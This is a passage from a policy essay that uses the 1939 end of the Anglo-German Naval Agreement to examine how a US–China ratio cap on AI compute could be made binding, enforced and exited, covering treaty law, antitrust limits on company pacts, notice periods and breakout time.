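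Germany then gave notice, as it had a right to do, that it would claim parity in submarines and build up to its limit in heavy cruisers. Hoerber dates the communication to 10 December. Germany cited a threat from the Soviet navy. Hoerber traces this claim to the Montreux negotiations of 1936, where Britain accepted a Soviet proposal to close the Bosporus in wartime. Germany argued in effect that the Soviet Union no longer needed ships to guard the Black Sea and could concentrate them in the Baltic.

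Britain answered on 14 December and sent a delegation to Berlin for the friendly discussion the notes required. On 30 December the Foreign Office announced that Germany had given notice "in accordance with the procedure laid down", as reported in Papers Past's *Naval Rights*. Admiral Andrew Cunningham met Raeder in Berlin the same day. Halifax had told the German ambassador that Britain would regard the talks as a test of German sincerity. The German side was so unyielding that the British concluded Germany did not want the talks to succeed.

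*German Claims* pointed out that the new submarines still counted towards the 35 per cent total. But Germany had about 180,000 tons of unused allowance, so it could have built all 45,000 tons of them without giving up any other ship. A trade-off between classes has no effect until a navy is close to its total.

Hitler approved Plan Z four weeks later and gave it priority over every other industrial project. Its ten battleships were the four that Germany had built or was building and the six that Hitler had ordered in 1937, now designed to displace about 56,200 tons each. By Hoerber's weights for the first four, the ten come to 485,400 tons:

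| Battleships only | Tons | Share of 525,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's allowance for all capital ships | 183,750 | 35 per cent |
| Plan Z | 485,400 | 92 per cent |

The plan also provided for 249 submarines. At an average of 500 tons, they would total 124,500 tons, far above even the 70,000 tons that parity with Britain would then have allowed.

The shortages that had kept Germany below 35 per cent continued after the limit ended, and it probably could not have fuelled this fleet if it had built it. The navy would have needed about 6 million tons of fuel a year by 1948, up from 1.4 million in 1936, and planners expected the whole country to produce less than 3.4 million tons of oil and diesel. When war began in September 1939, Germany had laid down only two of the six new battleships, and it soon cancelled them.

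German troops occupied Prague in mid-March 1939, and Britain responded on 31 March by guaranteeing Poland's independence. Hitler was furious. The next day, at the launch of the *Tirpitz* in Wilhelmshaven, he threatened to end the naval agreement if Britain continued its policy of "encirclement". Germany also began to withhold information about its shipbuilding.

On 28 April, the day Hitler spoke to the Reichstag, Theodor Kordt of the German embassy delivered the German memorandum, dated 27 April, to the Foreign Office. Papers Past's *Naval Treaty*, a report sent from England that day, gave the main British objection, that the agreement made no provision for denunciation.

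### The two memoranda

*Notenwechsel über die deutsch-britischen Flottenvereinbarungen* (1939), a German law journal's edition of the exchange, prints the original wording of the German memorandum. The memorandum states that Britain had removed the basis of the agreement and had thereby put it out of force ("außer Kraft gesetzt"). The German government thus claimed only to be recording that Britain had already ended the agreement. It did not claim a right to denounce it, although people usually call the memorandum a denunciation.

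Germany argued that it had offered the ratio in the conviction that war with Britain was excluded for ever, and on condition that Britain follow a friendly policy too. It said that both sides had stated this when they concluded the agreement, and that Hitler and Chamberlain had confirmed it in Munich. It claimed that Britain had now decided to oppose Germany in any war in Europe, even where no British interest was at stake. Germany concluded that the condition was no longer met and the agreement therefore no longer held.

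International lawyers call this kind of argument *rebus sic stantibus*, Latin for "things standing as they are". It holds that a treaty binds only while the circumstances on which the parties relied continue. The doctrine is respectable but convenient for any government that wants to leave a treaty, so it is important to show what the parties relied on.

The British government replied on 23 June. (The law journal gives 28 June.) It first disputed the facts. Its guarantees would take effect only if Germany attacked somebody, so Britain was not committed to opposing Germany in every war. It then went through the notes of 1935 and drew three points from them:

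- Both governments had called the agreement permanent, and paragraph 2(a) stated that the German fleet would "never exceed" 35 per cent.
- The stated purpose was to help limit navies generally. The notes did not mention a political understanding.
- Only exceptional building by other countries could reopen the ratio as a whole, and Germany did not allege any. Even then, paragraph 3 kept the ratio in place unless both governments agreed to change it.

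Britain also anticipated the German theory, arguing that even if the memorandum only stated that British conduct had ended the agreement, Germany could not properly make that claim without consulting Britain first.

Britain was right about almost all of this. Germany's position is especially hard to reconcile with paragraph 3, which settles what happens if the two governments disagree. The notes also don't support the German claim that both sides had made friendship a condition. They cover details as small as what to do with a fraction of a battleship, so Germany could easily have written down that the whole arrangement depended on peace with Britain.

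The British reply had two weaknesses. It asserted that the notes "clearly contemplated termination or modification only by mutual consultation", but the notes set out a procedure only for changing the ratio and do not mention termination. Britain had to infer from the word "permanent" that termination required consultation. The reply also did not address the Munich declaration, which was Germany's best evidence. Chamberlain had signed the declaration only seven months before the German memorandum, and both documents tied the naval agreement to lasting peace.

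The declaration still did not make the agreement conditional, because two governments can call a treaty a symbol of friendship without agreeing that it lapses when they quarrel. Another problem with Germany's argument is that British policy changed because of what Germany did in Prague. If a party could alarm its partner and then cite the partner's reaction as grounds for cancelling a treaty, no treaty would bind a party willing to do this.

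### What was left in force

The German government still promised to keep the qualitative limits of the 1937 agreement, to help avoid an unlimited arms race, and offered to negotiate a new arrangement. But it ended the exchange of information, so Britain had to take the promise on trust. The promise was false when Germany made it, at least for the largest ships, because the new battleships were already more than 11,000 tons over the 45,000-ton limit for a single ship. Germany laid down two of them that summer.

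Britain welcomed the offer cautiously. It replied that limits on individual ships would not be enough to restore confidence, and asked Germany to confirm that it would build no cruisers above 8,000 tons or with guns larger than 6.1 inches. Britain also cancelled its forecasts of British naval strength.

Britain asked when Germany wanted to discuss a new agreement and how Germany would ensure that neither side could denounce or change it without the other's consent. The second question was sensible but came too late to be useful, because the two countries were at war ten weeks later.

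Not everyone in London wanted to restore the old agreement. Chatfield, by then the minister for coordinating defence, advised the Cabinet that it might be better to let the agreement end if Hitler believed that accepting the 35 per cent limit had gained him a free hand in eastern Europe. As long as the agreement lasted, Hitler could accuse Britain of benefiting from the limit while denying him what he had been promised in return.

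### Why the agreement ended

A somewhat higher ratio would not have saved the agreement. Raeder had thought 35 per cent too low from the start, and a limit that one side resents is a poor basis for a permanent treaty, but the limit on the whole fleet had not yet stopped Germany from building a single ship. Plan Z's battleships alone would have needed a ratio of 92 per cent on the old treaty totals. Since 35 per cent was already Britain's maximum, no ratio would have suited both governments once Hitler wanted a fleet that could defeat the British one.

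A better explanation is that Germany expected British neutrality in return for accepting the limit, while Britain saw the agreement only as a way to limit a navy. There is good evidence that Germany didn't just invent this view in 1939 as an excuse. In July 1935, according to a document in the Nuremberg Trials Project, Raeder told his officers that Hitler's purpose was "to exclude the possibility of antagonism between Germany and England" for all future time. Göring complained in 1938 that Germany had got nothing in exchange, and Hitler linked the agreement to British neutrality that September.

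The misunderstanding explains when Germany left the agreement better than it explains why Germany decided to outbuild the limit. Hitler left four weeks after the guarantee to Poland, but he had approved Plan Z two months before the guarantee and ordered the six battleships more than a year before that. The misunderstanding could still explain the decision if he had already lost faith in British neutrality by the end of 1937, which is plausible. In that case, the Polish guarantee gave him an occasion to leave but was not the underlying reason.

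The third explanation is that Germany lost very little by leaving. The notes set no penalty. Britain took eight weeks to reply and withdrew only a set of forecasts. It could not restore the Versailles limits, which it had helped to end in 1935, and it was already rearming. In 1938 British officials had relied on the prospect of losing any general understanding with Britain to deter Germany from leaving, but by April 1939 Hitler no longer expected such an understanding.

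Germany did eventually suffer consequences for denouncing the agreement. The denunciation helped persuade Chamberlain's government to assemble a "peace front" of countries against Germany, and Hoerber dates a change in British naval priorities to it. Until then Britain had given priority to defending the empire. Afterwards it kept most of its battle fleet in home waters, within reach of the Mediterranean, and hoped that the United States would deal with the first Japanese threat. But the agreement had not set out these consequences in advance, so they did little to deter Germany from leaving.

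The misunderstanding was probably the main reason the agreement ended, and the lack of a penalty made it easy for Germany to leave. A penalty might have delayed Hitler, but it is hard to think of one that would have stopped him, given that he was prepared to risk war with Britain over Poland. We cannot tell from this case how much each cause would have done alone, because all of them were present at once. An exit clause would not obviously have helped either. The Washington treaty had one and Japan used it, although Britain at least got two years' notice.

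The case also cannot show whether a ratio holds once the capped party reaches it, because the agreement collapsed before Germany reached the main limit. Germany stayed below 35 per cent for almost four years, but it could not have built much faster anyway.

### The agreement as a test of intentions

British officials had hoped to learn Hitler's intentions from how Germany behaved under the agreement, but a limit that Germany could not yet reach was a weak test. A peaceful Germany would almost certainly stay below 35 per cent, and a hostile one very probably would too, because it lacked the shipyards to exceed the limit. If an official in 1935 put those probabilities at 95 and 90 per cent, and thought Germany equally likely to be peaceful or hostile, seeing Germany comply should have lowered the official's estimate that it was hostile only from 50 per cent to about 49.

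If Germany had already been at its limit in 1935, its compliance would have been better evidence of its intentions. A hostile Germany might then have had only a 20 per cent chance of keeping to the ratio, and compliance would have lowered the probability that Germany was hostile from 50 per cent to 17. The numbers are invented, but the difference between them comes from how much a hostile government has to give up to look peaceful. Germany also made the test easier to pass by understating the size of its battleships.

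Britain learned more from the agreement once Germany began trying to get out of it. Halifax used the reports of October 1938 to argue in Cabinet for a firmer policy, and the failure of the Berlin talks in December strengthened his case. These warnings were useful and came before the occupation of Prague, but they were late. Hitler had ordered the six battleships a year earlier, and counting finished ships could not have revealed the order.

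## How an AI ratio could be made binding, and how it could be left

In 1939 Britain had the better legal case, but no court to take it to and no penalty to apply. A ratio cap on AI would need a legal basis and somebody able to enforce it. That basis could be a treaty between states, a government's rule for its own companies, or a contract among the companies.

### A treaty between states

A treaty would bind the United States and China under international law. The main rules for treaties are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) quotes its rules on withdrawal. If a treaty does not mention withdrawal, a party may not withdraw unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to. A party can plead a fundamental change of circumstances only if those circumstances were an essential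 basis of its consent and the change radically transforms its remaining obligations. Germany would have failed the second condition in 1939, because the British guarantee to Poland did not change Germany's obligations under the ratio. The United States never ratified the convention but treats much of it as customary law.

Enforcement is the weak point. The usual remedies are sanctions or an appeal to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. Finke assumes that the great powers would face only minor material consequences for a breach and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies on sanctions, export controls and, if necessary, the disruption of dangerous projects. A coalition seems more likely to do that to a small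 country than to either of its two leaders.

Each government would also need power over its own companies. China would have to divide its allowance among its developers and enforce each one's quota. The United States, as the reference party, would have no limit to impose, but it would have to make American companies report their chips and admit inspectors. Congress would probably have to pass a law to require this.

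By December 2026 the two governments had agreed on much less. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions of what they announced in September. They set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due in November. The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using President Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese called it an AI dialogue.

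The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they agreed to establish minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it, shortly after the United States had tightened its chip export controls. As Udinmwen noted, neither government explained how the agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions would work. These announcements include no limit on compute and no way to check one, whereas the notes of 1935 included a rule for what to do when the ratio produced a fraction of a battleship.

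### A government's rule for its own companies

A national law would be much easier to enforce, because a regulator can fine a company and a court can order it to stop. The law would apply only within the country, though the government might have some influence abroad through export controls.

Amodei outlined such a law for the United States in November. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. According to passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, and complying with it would not protect a company from being sued for harm.

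None of this is a ratio, and a ratio would be a strange choice for a national law. A government with authority over two companies can give both the same fixed limit. If it held every other company to a percentage of the largest one's compute, the largest company would set the limit for its competitors, and the law would prevent any of them from overtaking it. A ratio makes more sense between states, where nobody has authority over both parties.

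Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research than adopt Amodei's plan to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that decisions to block a model will inevitably involve contested judgements, given the current state of risk assessment. A company would have less room to dispute a count of its chips than a judgement of this kind.

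### An agreement among companies

American companies could write a ratio into a contract without waiting for Congress, but the contract would probably be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially strict with competitors who agree to limit their output. Compute limits how many customers an AI company can serve and how good its models are, even though it is not what the company sells.

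Suppose company A has a million chips and company B agrees to stay at 35 per cent of that, or 350,000. If A shuts down 200,000 chips and raises its prices, B would normally add chips and take A's unhappy customers. Under the pact, B's limit falls to 280,000, so it has to shut down 70,000 chips. Customers lose 270,000 chips' worth of service, and A can raise its prices knowing that B cannot expand to undercut it. Someone who wants to slow AI down may like a ratio because a cut by the leader also lowers the follower's limit, but a competition lawyer would object to it for the same reason.

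The companies could not rely on the contract either. Courts generally refuse to enforce an illegal agreement, so a company that kept to the ratio could not sue one that broke it.

Public statements in favour of slowing down can be enough to prompt a lawsuit. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed national class of paying users. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, their main evidence is that on 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, and that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, publicly endorsed his proposals the same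 day. They also cite *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement in which 1,386 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace.

This looks like weak evidence of an agreement, since executives can say that an industry should slow down without promising each other anything. The plaintiffs now lack a definite commitment with the parties and the number written down, and a signed ratio would give them one.

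Amodei had anticipated the antitrust problem in his September essay, which asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as reported in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption to start work. A waiver for conversations would not cover a ratio, because a ratio restricts what the companies do after they have talked.

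Some senators wanted to go further and tried to get an antitrust exemption for AI through Congress, according to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The administration called this request "moat-digging", reflecting a common suspicion that the leading companies want to keep new competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it a ruse. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

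Antitrust experts are also mostly against an exemption. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel it had assembled whether rival AI companies that agree to slow down need special protection. The most common answer in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was that they need no exemption but would benefit from official guidance. One expert warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another cited the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. The society had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Court refused to accept public safety as a justification for suppressing competition.

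The Justice Department could give guidance in a business review letter, which states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The letter would help a little, but it does not bind private plaintiffs, so subscribers could still sue. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are also revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors for the first time since 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

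The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have some room to cooperate under existing law. Shared methods for testing models would be fairly easy to defend, while a pact that limits a competitor's capacity would be among the hardest. Companies that want such a pact would do better to ask Congress to impose limits, which even the plaintiffs in the September lawsuit do not object to.

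### One company slowing down alone

The plaintiffs also accept that a company may decide on its own to slow down. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January. It planned to use the time to protect the models better against theft and improve their alignment, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research into future models. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

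The AI Futures Project estimated how far such measures would postpone dangerous AI, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the project's model for a separate estimate:

| Measure | Lifland | Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2 to 3 days | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait before research use | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all office work | 37 days to superintelligence |
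| Longer wait before research use | 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days) | 126 days (60 days) |

The six-week delay achieves so little in the model because Anthropic's other research continues. The effect of a waiting period is also weakened because researchers keep using the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Lifland's figures are medians with a wide spread, and he thinks the two-to-three-day figure is slightly too low. The waiting-period estimates also assume that companies apply the rule repeatedly as AI improves.

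Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things, so they could both be right. A six-week delay may set Anthropic back considerably in the race while hardly changing when the technology arrives. That makes delay unattractive for a company acting alone, and the employees' statement in July described the "intense competitive pressure" on companies and countries not to slow down unilaterally. A ratio would ease some of that pressure on the leader by preventing its rival from catching up. Anthropic's own delay, by contrast, is unenforceable and doesn't limit anyone else.

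Lifland and Amodei also disagree about how much a domestic slowdown could achieve. Lifland thinks that making AI very safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would need an international agreement. Amodei considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first (quoted in Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

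### Planning the end of an agreement

Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, concentrates on how the restrictions in an AI treaty should end, while most proposals concentrate on the restrictions themselves. Finke has in mind an agreement to a fixed limit on training compute, signed by China and the members of NATO, with a few weaker countries outside it.

A signatory may want to leave an agreement because the agreement has achieved its purpose or because the signatory has changed its mind. A good agreement should make the first more likely and the second less likely. Earlier treaties offer little guidance on the first. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that stated what would have to be achieved before the whole treaty lapsed. Their exit clauses mostly deal with a single state that wants to leave early.

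Finke judges possible conditions for loosening the limits by four standards, in this order of importance: whether they track the danger, whether they leave states enough sovereignty, whether everyone can tell when they are met, and whether they have worked before. The standards conflict. Everyone can tell when a fixed expiry date has passed, but the date has no connection to whether AI has become safe, and developers could spend the last years before it preparing to race. A condition based on progress in safety research would track the danger better, but nobody yet knows how to define sufficient progress.

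Finke proposes postponing the definition. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the signatories could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

The four-month notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre for them. The signatories need to be free of their limits before that country can overtake them. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, but one company completed a frontier facility in about four, so Finke chose the shorter figure. Four months is fairly short, as about 72 per cent of the 86 international agreements in one study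 had longer notice periods.

Without such an outsider, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputes over withdrawal from two nuclear treaties. The Washington treaty is weak support, because it let any party leave after fourteen years with two years' notice and without giving a reason.

A ratio between two rivals also needs notice to warn one if the other is leaving to overtake it, which Finke's scenario does not involve. If China left for that reason, the United States would want as long a warning as possible. But a long notice period would hold China back if it were leaving because an outsider was catching up, while the outsider kept building. A treaty could require four months' notice when an outsider passes a stated size and a year or more in every other case.

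### Breakout time

How much notice the other side needs depends on breakout time, the time a party needs, after leaving or breaking an agreement, to gain a decisive advantage. Some of the steps involved can be timed:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Building the battleship *King George V*, 1937–40 | 47 months |
| Fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre | 12 months |
| Fastest completed frontier data centre | About 4 months |
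| A long training run on chips already installed (the earlier example) | 100 days |
| Moving installed chips from serving customers to training | Possibly hours |

In 1939 Germany had about a fifth of the British Commonwealth's tonnage. If that ratio had kept growing by 23 per cent a year, Germany would have needed nearly eight years to reach parity. Leaving the agreement therefore gave Germany no quick advantage in large ships, and Britain had time to respond even without notice.

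A country that leaves an AI agreement may benefit much sooner, because a ratio cap does not make anyone give up the chips they have. If the United States had 9 million H200-equivalents, a 35 per cent ratio would let China have 3.15 million. If the same treaty also limited single training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure in the draft treaty, China could pass that limit about two hours after leaving, using a tenth of its chips at 40 per cent of their top speed. In six days it could match Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used for the whole training of GPT-5. Connecting 315,000 chips well enough to do this would be difficult engineering, but China could have done much of it beforehand while the chips were serving customers.

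The immediate gain from leaving is smaller if the treaty limits only the stock of chips. China could already use its chips as it liked, so leaving would not free any of them. China would have to add more, and a factory cannot produce millions of chips in a few weeks. A reserve of uninstalled chips would shorten the wait. The 600,000 or so H200s stored in Hong Kong this autumn would raise a Chinese stock from 900,000 to 1.5 million, or from 10 to almost 17 per cent of the American total, as soon as China had buildings and power for them. A treaty should therefore count chips in warehouses too.

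The percentage also affects how long a breakout takes. If a country's share grows by half each year after it leaves, it needs 5.7 years to reach parity from 10 per cent, but 2.6 years from 35 per cent. A higher ratio is easier for China to accept, but it gives the United States less warning.

### What might have held Germany in 1939

A notice period would have done little by itself. Under the Washington treaty's two-year rule, Germany would have stayed bound until April 1941, but on every estimate it could not have passed 35 per cent before 1942 anyway. It could have spent the two years building ships that would enter service after the limit expired. A four-month notice period would have ended on 28 August 1939, four days before Germany invaded Poland. For notice to work, the limit has to cover what a party is building as well as what it has finished, and inspections have to continue until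 the notice period ends. In an AI treaty, that would mean counting chips on order and half-built data centres. Four months is slightly longer than the 100-day training run, so the remaining party would have to start its response at once.

Compulsory consultation can be useful even when the talks fail. The submarine talks of December 1938 did not change Germany's position, but their failure warned British ministers. If the notes had required such talks before either side left the agreement, Germany could not have ended it by memorandum without openly breaking a written rule.

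The rule on what the parties may do during talks matters more than the duty to hold them. Unlike the submarine limit, the overall ratio stayed in place unless both governments agreed to change it. An AI treaty could use the same rule with a time limit, so that neither party could exceed the cap during, say, 60 days of talks. The new US–China dialogue would be an obvious place for those talks, though so far it is only for exchanging views.

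The 1935 notes already allowed a review if other countries undertook "abnormal and exceptional construction", but Germany did not use it. Germany's grievance in 1939 was the British guarantee to Poland, which had nothing to do with the size of any navy. A wider clause covering political changes would have given Hitler a lawful excuse to leave. A review clause is more promising for AI because Finke's outsider is a realistic danger, but it would need a numerical trigger. A review might begin when any third country's chip stock passes half the capped party's, which would require chip records from countries that had not signed.

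A ratio is particularly weak at penalising a party that leaves. Under an ordinary mutual limit, a party that leaves also frees its rival, which is itself a deterrent. Under a ratio, the reference party has no limit to be freed from. Britain could already build as many battleships as it could afford, so Germany's departure in April 1939 gave it almost no new freedom.

The penalty therefore has to come from outside the agreement. Germany was short of raw materials and foreign currency, so a trade penalty fixed in advance would have hurt it. But Britain had ruled out sanctions in 1935 and could not have promised one without changing its policy. The United States could more easily promise to stop all exports of AI chips if China left without notice. That would deter China only while it wanted the chips, and the Chinese government held back approval for large imports this autumn. China would also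 want a penalty against the United States, perhaps a halt to Chinese exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need.

An automatic penalty also needs a clear trigger. If inspectors cannot tell 10 per cent from 14, a measurement error could start a trade war. It would be safer to tie the penalty to an unmistakable act, such as expelling inspectors or closing a registered data centre to them. The equivalent in 1939 came in April, before Hitler's speech, when Germany began withholding information about its shipbuilding.

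Britain had no physical means of stopping work in German shipyards and no realistic way to get one. For AI, Finke describes proposals in which the signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development by withholding its key. For example, a chip might need new signed permission from both governments every month and stop working without it. That would lengthen breakout time more than any treaty clause, because a country that left would first have to replace its chips or break their security.

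It would also require each government to give its main rival a switch that could turn off the computers in its own banks and hospitals. A lock that stopped only large training runs would be easier to accept, but engineers would have to build a chip that could recognise such a run. Existing security hardware would probably not withstand tampering by a government that had the chips in its own buildings. Finke assumes that no such system will be ready.

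The draft treaty would start more simply, by putting every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility and giving inspectors continuing access to the chips. It would develop tamper-resistant controls later. Slow connections between groups of chips, which Scher and Thiergart proposed as a check on use, would also restrain a country, because it would have to rewire its data centres before it could start a very large run. A government could still expel the inspectors and begin rewiring, but others would notice.

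### A government that is determined to leave

None of this binds a government determined to escape the limit. Hitler was willing to go to war with Britain, so a notice clause would not have deterred him. States can also escape a treaty without using its withdrawal clause. Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty before the treaty expired, accusing the United States of breaking it. North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and although many other members do not recognise the withdrawal, it has since built nuclear weapons.

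A notice clause can still be useful without stopping anyone from leaving, if it gives the other side time to respond. North Korea first announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993 and reversed the decision before the notice period ended. Japan's two years' notice did not save the Washington treaty, but it let Britain prepare. Britain laid down the *King George V* on the first day after the treaty lapsed, which it could hardly have done if Japan had left without notice.

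The reply is more convincing for a ratio than for an equal limit, because the reference party starts with more. At 35 per cent, the United States would have almost three times as many chips as China on the day China left, and it could also move chips from customers to research. That move would take less than two years, but the United States would need to learn of the departure within days and to have decided beforehand which customers would lose service. Britain took eight weeks to answer the German memorandum. In that time, the chips in the earlier example could do nine times the computation used to train GPT-5.
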